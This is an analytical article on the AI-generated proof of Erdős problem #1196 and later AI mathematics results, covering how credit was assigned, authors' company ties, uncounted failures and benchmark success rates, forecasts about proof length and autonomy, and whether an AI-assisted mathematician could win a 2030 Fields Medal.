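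The account by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing wrongly credits the 13 April solution to a team. Crediting a team makes more sense for the later paper, which eight people wrote to explain the existing solution and which contains much more than the original proof. Quanta described the paper as "resolving" #1196, as a mathematician might when citing the result, since mathematicians cite papers rather than chats.

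The paper's author list is little help in assigning credit. It is alphabetical, so Price's fifth place has no significance, and it leaves out the model. One forum user had ChatGPT draw a poster called "The Glorious One plus Eight" about the paper, apparently counting the AI as a ninth contributor. OpenAI, by contrast, listed the author simply as "OpenAI" when it published its solution to the unit distance problem in May.

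A similar case came from a collection of unsolved problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The mathematician Will Brian had contributed a conjecture that he and Paul Larson published in 2019 and couldn't prove. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* congratulated Barreto and Price, who "first elicited a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro", and said that they could be co-authors with Brian on any resulting paper. Another user, Geby Jaff, got a solution shortly afterwards. "Elicited" is a good word because it recognises that somebody had to ask, without implying that that person found the argument. The offer also shows that Price's authorship of the #1196 paper was not an isolated case.

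Bloom wrote that the problem was "solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)", a credit that is hard to improve on, and referred readers to the eight authors for an account of the proof and the method. Tao also put the AI first, calling the solution "an autonomous AI query (by the fifth author)". Among the journalists, Castelvecchi came closest to Bloom's version, writing that Price "got" the tool to solve the problem. None of these short credits mentions Barreto or Lichtman's hour of reading, but they correctly identify the source of the proof.

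### Who had ties to AI companies?

Several people who assessed or developed the proof had links to companies with an interest in it. The paper lists Alexeev's affiliation as OpenAI, which made the model and also Codex, the program he used for his Lean proofs. Castelvecchi cites the paper under Alexeev's name but doesn't say that he works at OpenAI, and Quanta doesn't name Alexeev.

Barreto is a more awkward case because he was quoted praising the model. The Decoder's three-paragraph report mentioned his planned move to OpenAI right beside that praise. The longer articles by Scientific American, Castelvecchi and Quanta described him only as a Cambridge student. That was accurate, since the paper also lists him at Queens' College and nothing in these accounts shows that he had already started at OpenAI, but their readers didn't learn about the planned move.

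The paper identifies Lichtman only by his position at Stanford, as do Scientific American, the BBC, Castelvecchi and Quanta. Readers discussing the proof online said he was also involved with Math Inc. and called this a conflict of interest. Castelvecchi wrote about Lichtman and Math Inc. in the same article but didn't mention any connection between them. The paper's acknowledgements list Tao's funding and the AI tools the authors used, but no links to companies.

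If the online readers were right about the connection, it matters little to whether the theorem is true, because Math Inc. published its Lean code and anyone can rerun it and inspect the statement it proves. The connection matters more for opinions about how good the proof is, since no program can check whether an argument belongs in The Book. On the other hand, Lichtman was praising a solution to a problem he had wanted to solve himself.

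Castelvecchi also got an opinion from Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who isn't an author of the paper and is critical of the hype around AI in mathematics. Litt called the result "reasonably interesting". This is much weaker praise than Lichtman's, but more than Litt would say for the AI solutions to Erdős problems from the preceding months.

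## What one reported success leaves out

Price got the proof of #1196 from one prompt and 80 minutes of reasoning, but he never presented that as typical. In a reply to a comment on Bloom's forum, he contrasted it with "some other problems like 851", which took "over 20 continuations" (further rounds with the model after its first answer) and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning time. He seems to have got an answer to #851 in the end, and the post doesn't mention any problems on which he made no progress.

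### The attempts nobody counted

Neither Price nor Barreto appears to have published a count of their failures. They had been giving ChatGPT batches of randomly chosen problems since December, and Price didn't really expect anything to come of it, which suggests most attempts failed. By April the total could have been a few dozen or several hundred.

The number of attempts matters because a low success rate still produces successes if people try often enough. If a model solves 2 percent of the problems it receives, someone who tries 100 of them has about an 87 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. If that person announces only the success, which is called reporting bias, everyone else sees one prompt and one proof.

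A success rate of 2 percent is realistic for the months before #1196. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tracked AI attempts at Erdős problems and found success rates of one to two percent. It also reported Tao's warning that negative results rarely get published, while positive ones go viral.

According to Quanta, a team led by Google DeepMind reported in January that it had run the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May a second DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

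Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of a single problem. The nine successes covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

These rates measure success across many problems. The chance of repeating a success on #1196 is much higher. Eight of Arb Research's ten repeat runs produced a claimed proof. So Price's experience was probably fairly typical of the model's work on #1196, but very unusual for open problems in general.

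### Tao's objections, applied to #1196

Tao gave a public lecture on AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. In the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he complained that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical abilities was not "gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He listed several faults, which Adamczewski and Bloom sort into four kinds: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and contamination by earlier literature. Tao was describing the evidence in general, but one can ask how far each fault affects #1196.

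Reporting bias includes Price's own uncounted failures and those of anyone else who gave #1196 to a chatbot before him. Nobody knows how many people did. One reader in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread wrote that people had already run all the Erdős problems through language models, and that the new proof therefore showed the models were getting stronger. Others objected that a model's output varies from run to run, and that an older model might have succeeded with another prompt or better luck.

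The first reader's premise is doubtful too. Bloom's site listed 1,179 problems early in 2026. If he numbers them in the order he adds them, #1196 had not been added by then, and people who worked through the list in 2025 would not have come across it.

The chat shows how long the model took, but not how much computing it used. The attempt cost Price nothing extra because he had a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which someone else had originally paid for. The cost to OpenAI is unknown.

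A report of one success also leaves out the cost of failures. In its May experiment, DeepMind paid for about 39 attempts for every success. At $300 an attempt, that would come to roughly $12,000 per solution. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, it said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, found no mention of how many other problems the company had spent that much on without success.

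The extent of human guidance is much better documented for #1196 than for most AI results. Anyone can read the chat and see that Price gave the model no mathematical help. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the prompts and interactions behind other announced results, including several from AI companies, are not public.

A public chat can't show whether there were earlier, private ones, so readers have to rely on Price's description of the proof as "one-shot". He had also spent months learning how to prompt the model, including not telling it that a problem was open, which is a kind of guidance even though it involves no mathematics. Quanta compared his usual routine of feeding answers into fresh chats to the "harnesses or scaffolds" that companies build to automate such repetition. He would have had far more room to steer the model in the 20 or more rounds on #851, and his post doesn't say what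 he typed in them.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known techniques in a way that can amount to real research. Problem #1196 belongs near the second end. Nobody has found an earlier proof, and Lichtman would probably have known of one, but the von Mangoldt function and Lubell's random chains were both in the literature. Castelvecchi placed some of Price and Barreto's previous solutions closer to the first end, as mostly rehashing known techniques.

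It can take time to establish whether a problem solved by AI was still open. Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of another problem, #281, "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Earlier proofs then turned up, though The Decoder reported that he found the model's proof "rather different" from them.

### Running the prompt again

The readers who tried Price's prompt the weekend after the magazine article appeared got mixed results. GPT-5.5 Pro returned a proof in 17 minutes, an unspecified Pro model took 20 minutes to give an answer that the reader couldn't check, and the free version failed. Another reader in the pr337h4m thread, also using a Pro model, received an answer with no thinking time and wondered whether ChatGPT had stored the result or switched to a different model.

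These reports are weak evidence. The proof had been public for 12 days, and instructing the model not to search made copying less likely but didn't rule it out. GPT-5.5 Pro was also newer than the model Price had used, so its training might have included something about the solution. Arb Research's runs don't have that second weakness, because they used GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced the original proof and so was trained before the proof existed.

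One run of each model is also too little to show that the newer model was almost five times as fast, and the settings may have differed. The readers chose #1196 because they had just heard that the prompt worked on it, so even if every rerun had succeeded, they would have learned nothing about how the prompt does on other problems.

### Why Erdős problems suit AI

Quanta gave two main reasons why AI has done so well on Erdős problems. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) or graph theory (the study of networks), which have been more accessible to language models than other fields. The problems also vary widely in difficulty, and AI's abilities are just as uneven, so a model that fails on most of the list can still solve some.

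Bloom made the search practical by gathering Erdős's problems into a single public collection. Lichtman told Quanta that the problems had been scattered over more than 1,000 papers, and that AI companies realised the collection "could effectively be a benchmark". Anyone with an AI subscription could use it the same way. Bloom was surprised that, until May, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, rather than from companies with more advanced ones.

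According to Bloom's paper with Adamczewski, many of the problems AI solved were also obscure and forgotten until his site popularised them, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the rush of AI solutions, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, some because people had rediscovered or verified old proofs.

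#1196 fits only part of this description. It is a problem in number theory that takes one sentence to state, and it turned out to have a short proof. That probably helped, because Castelvecchi reported in May that current models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages. But #1196 wasn't obscure. Lichtman had thought about it for years and discussed it with other experts, which is why its solution impressed mathematicians more than most of the earlier ones had.

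### A test that counts the failures

In August, Epoch AI and Bloom tried to measure how often AI can solve the harder Erdős problems. They fixed a list of 68 conjectures in advance and reported the result for every one. A model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

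Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, gave results for five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. It disproved #74 for $218 and proved #126 for $247, taking about 15 hours on each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. GPT-5.4 Pro, the model Price had used, was not among the five.

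With so few successes, small decisions affect the score. Astra also disproved #1 during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices. Including it would have raised the score to 4.4 percent.

Bloom had previously criticised using his site as a benchmark because its problems are so uneven. For this test he picked about a tenth of the 652 that were still open, choosing those he considered the most difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective" and admits a bias towards his own interests. Seven of the problems, for example, are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

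The 3 percent therefore can't be applied to an average Erdős problem, which would be easier than these. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre before August. He and Adamczewski name three famous ones, #90, #146 and #183, as the most notable that AI has solved, and #1196 isn't among them.

The Lean requirement probably lowers the score as well. GPT-5.4 Pro didn't have to write its proof of #1196 in Lean, but in this benchmark a model has to find a proof and formalise it within the same budget. Formalising a proof can be an enormous job. Epoch AI cites the unit distance problem, #90, for which OpenAI's proof was 18 pages and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

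First Proof, another project that reports its failures, shows how much the results depend on the choice of problems. Mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research that they had already answered but never posted online. Tao reported that for seven of the ten, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. Expert referees graded the solutions, which were written in ordinary language.

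| What the AI was given | Result |
|---|---|
| 700 problems listed as open (DeepMind, January) | 4 new solutions, 9 forgotten ones found |
| 353 formal statements (DeepMind, May) | 9 resolved |
| 10 research questions with unpublished answers (First Proof, second batch) | 7 solved by at least one of four systems |
| 68 hard open conjectures (FrontierMath Erdős) | 2 solved by GPT-6 Astra, none by four other models |
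| #1196, ten times (Arb Research) | 8 claimed proofs |

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved #74 in all six attempts, #126 in all four, #1 in two of four, and #548 and #571 in one of three each. It made 172 attempts at 56 others and solved none. As with #1196, the choice of problem seems to have mattered far more than luck in a particular run.

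In September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on such problems as "real but still fairly uncommon", but they soon became more common. By 29 October, according to the project's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This quarter of the list isn't comparable with Astra's 3 percent, because it includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and after any number of attempts.

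## Forecasts attached to the story and how they have fared

Castelvecchi opened his Nature feature of 21 May with Price's proof and then asked whether AI would conquer mathematics, so several forecasts about the field became attached to #1196. In one of them, Thang Luong, who heads the Superhuman Reasoning team at Google DeepMind, hoped that "perhaps by 2030" AI and mathematicians "can jointly win a Fields Medal", the most prestigious award in mathematics.

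### What Luong hoped for

Luong expressed a hope rather than a prediction, and hedged it with "perhaps". He gave no probability, so his remark doesn't show how likely he thought the outcome was. He also spoke of a success shared by mathematicians and AI. Shortening his remark to "AI could win a Fields Medal by 2030" would leave out the mathematicians, and changing "could" to "will" would also remove his doubt.

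Readers of the feature could easily make this mistake. Just before quoting Luong, Castelvecchi wrote that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, and others thought it "only a matter of time" before AI autonomously matched the greatest mathematicians and then surpassed them. Readers may combine the autonomy in that forecast with the date in Luong's, though Castelvecchi doesn't report either man predicting both.

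"By 2030" also now leaves only one ceremony, in 2030, because the medals are awarded every four years at the International Congress of Mathematicians and the 2026 congress took place two months after the feature. Howlett (2026) reported from Philadelphia on 23 July, in *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals*, that the winners were Hong Wang, Yu Deng, John Pardon and Jacob Tsimerman.

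### Five results between May and December

OpenAI announced the first of five major results on 20 May, the day before the feature's date. One of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős problem #90, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected at most about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, only slightly more than n. The model found arrangements with more than that. According to Nature's *AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge* (2026), it needed a single prompt from mathematicians at the company. Physics World quoted OpenAI's announcement, in which the number theorist Arul Shankar credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

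On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works for Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that he said he found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that if a map given by polynomials changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The conjecture dates from 1939, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Quién es Levent Alpöge?* (2026), and other mathematicians checked the counterexample by calculation within days. The two-dimensional case is still open.

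In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof on the 26th, with a version in Lean. The result also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space it takes to turn a needle in every direction.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written programs had checked the argument.

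OpenAI released six papers dated 4 December that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The company attributes them to an unnamed internal model. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. One such sphere is enough to refute the conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists.

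Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was especially fast. In August Anthropic reported that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself", though the attempt led to a related result. Alpöge dates his successful work to the 41 days from 6 October to 16 November.

### Proof length and Lean

Luong was the only person in the feature to give numbers in a forecast of what the models could do. Current models, according to the feature, could manage three or four pages at most. Luong said the models Google was testing internally already did better and might reach ten pages soon. A hundred pages was "not within their capabilities right now", he said, but Google was working towards it.

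Several later reports give page counts. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* does so for a set of proofs that OpenAI released on 1 August. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats Alpöge's figure for his own proof. *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) gives the length of the main Poincaré paper, and *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) gives the total for the Poincaré papers.

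| Result | Announced | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 20 May | 18 pages |
| Ten results from OpenAI | 1 August | 249 pages in total |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | More than 250,000 pages in written versions; about 17 million lines of Lean |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | 4 December | 177 pages for the main paper; about 465 for all six |

The limit of three or four pages was thus out of date by the time the feature appeared, at least for models the public couldn't use. The forecast that ten pages would come soon was correct, since the August results averaged about 25 pages each.

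The hundred-page mark is harder to judge. The Riemann proof was more than two thousand times that length, but Alpöge guided the work and published it as computer code. The main Poincaré paper is closer to what Luong had in mind, a long argument that a model wrote out in ordinary mathematical language. However, the Lean proof took a different route from that paper, so it doesn't confirm the paper's 177 pages. 杨 also notes OpenAI's warning that parts of the release without a Lean version may contain problems. Luong had said only that a hundred pages was out of reach "right now", so none of this contradicts him, but it does suggest that the limit lasted about half a year.

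His remark about Lean has held up less well. He told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize" and that the rest required natural language. But Alpöge published the Riemann proof only in Lean and considered the written text not yet fit to show anyone. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so it had to supply whatever Mathlib lacked. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the checks finished without errors and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

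Luong also called longer proofs a mixed blessing, because human referees already had too much to read. Around the time of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it. So far, the models have both added to referees' reading and helped them get through it.

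### Bubeck's matter of time

The view that Castelvecchi attributed to Bubeck has no deadline, so it could never strictly turn out wrong. But for it to come true, an AI must autonomously produce work at the level of the greatest mathematicians.

Past Fields Medals help in judging the first condition. Michael Freedman proved the topological version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in 1982 and received a medal in 1986. The OpenAI model answered the smooth version, which his work had left open. More recently, Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025, and Howlett's article lists "spinning pencils" among the subjects recognised by the 2026 medals. Three months after Wang received her medal, OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture for every dimension. Judged by subject and difficulty, AI was producing work of medal standard before the end of 2026.

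Autonomy is less clear. The Riemann proof doesn't qualify as autonomous, because Alpöge chose the problem, had secretly aimed to solve it since he was a student, and spent years learning the tools he thought he would need. He describes Claude as his main technical collaborator and says it far surpassed him in the final stretch. This partnership is closer to Luong's hope than to Bubeck's view.

The Poincaré papers are a better candidate. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), whose title compares the problem's difficulty to that of the Riemann hypothesis, notes that all six papers name "OpenAI" as the only author. The company's mathematicians could still have helped, but Torres cites a Quanta report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so it would be no surprise if the model needed little help here either. Bubeck's second condition has probably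 been met too, less than seven months after he spoke to Nature.

### Litt's puzzle and the forecast nobody made

Daniel Litt gave #1196 only faint praise, but he thought the sceptics were wrong about AI's potential. He was puzzled that the systems weren't already making big discoveries, since they knew far more mathematics than any person, reasoned well and never got tired or discouraged. He said people might have some "secret sauce", but "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math".

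Litt's view looks the best in hindsight of all those in the feature. He was unimpressed by what AI had done so far but still expected much more of it. The discoveries he found missing began to arrive almost at once. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solution of the unit distance conjecture and two other famous Erdős problems "a watershed moment". Castelvecchi (2026) gave the sceptics one piece of good news on 12 June, reporting in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on the First Proof questions, but that headline would have been hard to defend by December.

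Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University declined to forecast, saying he did not "even dare to think what the future will be in five years" and that "at this point anything can happen". His caution was sensible, because anyone who had committed to a five-year forecast in May would probably have had to revise it by Christmas.

Mark Sellke, another OpenAI mathematician, expected that "for a while" people would still decide which problems to study. All five big results fit this forecast, because each answers a well-known question that people had posed long before. The August work on the Riemann hypothesis is a small exception, since Claude produced a result nobody had asked for and offered to write it up as a paper.

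A week after the feature, François Charton of the start-up Axiom Math told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" for AI and would probably remain so for some time. He meant inventing new concepts and frameworks, as opposed to proving stated theorems. Nobody can score this forecast yet, because people don't understand the Riemann proof well enough to say whether it contains a new theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta, as Torres reports, that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like an enormous recombination of existing tools. But the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote of "the new ideas in this proof". Rubinstein has begun a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The second draft had 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements, none of which it proved outright.

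### Stronger views, and Todd's scores

Jacob Tsimerman, one of the new medallists, went further than anyone in the feature. 虎嗅网's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026) reported that he expects AI to surpass people at mathematics soon. He had stopped taking doctoral students because the profession might cease to exist, and was about to join OpenAI's safety department. He was one of nine mathematicians who had checked the unit distance result, and had tried the same idea himself but given up because it was taking too long. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reported harsh criticism of his decision to leave research. Four months later Alpöge, whose undergraduate thesis Tsimerman had supervised, published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

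Tsimerman's forecast deserves more weight than most because he made some personal sacrifice to act on it. It would be odd to dismiss his view because he was about to join an AI company if that view was why he was joining.

On 24 October, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI, not just about mathematics, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd himself had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

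What Luong and Bubeck told Nature about mathematics was hardly too bold, even though their employers compete to build these systems. Luong's page counts were exceeded within months. Todd's result for company leaders may be a weak reason to discount the two men's forecasts, because he published his scores before the Riemann and Poincaré results came out.

### Who could receive a medal in 2030?

None of this guarantees a medal, because a committee awards medals to people, not theorems. According to the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medal* page, the union's executive committee chooses a Fields Medal Committee, which must pick at least two medallists, preferably four, and consider the diversity of mathematical fields. The medal recognises both existing work and "the promise of future achievement". Candidates must not turn 40 before 1 January of the congress year, so the 2030 medallists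 will have been born in 1990 or later.

Under these rules, a "joint" medal most naturally means one for a mathematician whose best work relied on AI. Nothing on the page forbids this, and mathematicians have long used computers in their research.

The current Fields Medal rules probably don't allow an AI to be named as a co-winner. The International Mathematical Union's *Statutes for the Chern Medal Award*, which govern a different prize, refer to "living, natural persons, regardless of age or vocation". The Fields Medal page has no such phrase, but its age limit is based on birthdays, which clearly assumes a human candidate. The page doesn't provide for a shared medal either. The union could change its rules, as it did in 1966 when it allowed up to four medals at each congress, but so far nothing suggests that it plans to.

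Alpöge is an obvious test case. He was born on 1 April 1992, so he will be 38 at the 2030 congress and still eligible. He also had a strong record before 2026, including joint work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a general method can decide if an equation has whole-number solutions. A committee could honour him for the Riemann hypothesis without changing the rules, but it would have to decide how much of the achievement was his. The phrase about future promise makes this harder, because his next results may depend just as much on the model. The Poincaré papers may be equally important, but they carry only a company's name, so the committee would have nobody to give a medal to.

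Credit can also be disputed. In August Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that the Euler equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In September OpenAI announced a similar result for the related Navier–Stokes equations. The News International's *Chinese Fields Medalist winner makes unusual AI bet* (2026) said this had "rattled the mathematical community". According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the two sides disagree about who saw what and when.

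Another prize body, the Clay Mathematics Institute, has already had to respond to a proof of this kind. It offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, one of which was the Riemann hypothesis, and it addressed Alpöge's announcement on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute called the proof historic but held that formal verification alone doesn't satisfy its rules. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must win broad acceptance.

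The Fields committee isn't bound by those rules, but its members may well feel the same way. Jeremy Avigad told Castelvecchi in May that mathematicians didn't want AI "just outputting stuff and saying 'Yes, the theorem is true'", which is close to what they got in November. If the committee values understanding most, the person who best explains the Riemann proof could be as strong a candidate as the one who obtained it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years, and the 2030 committee will have less than four years.
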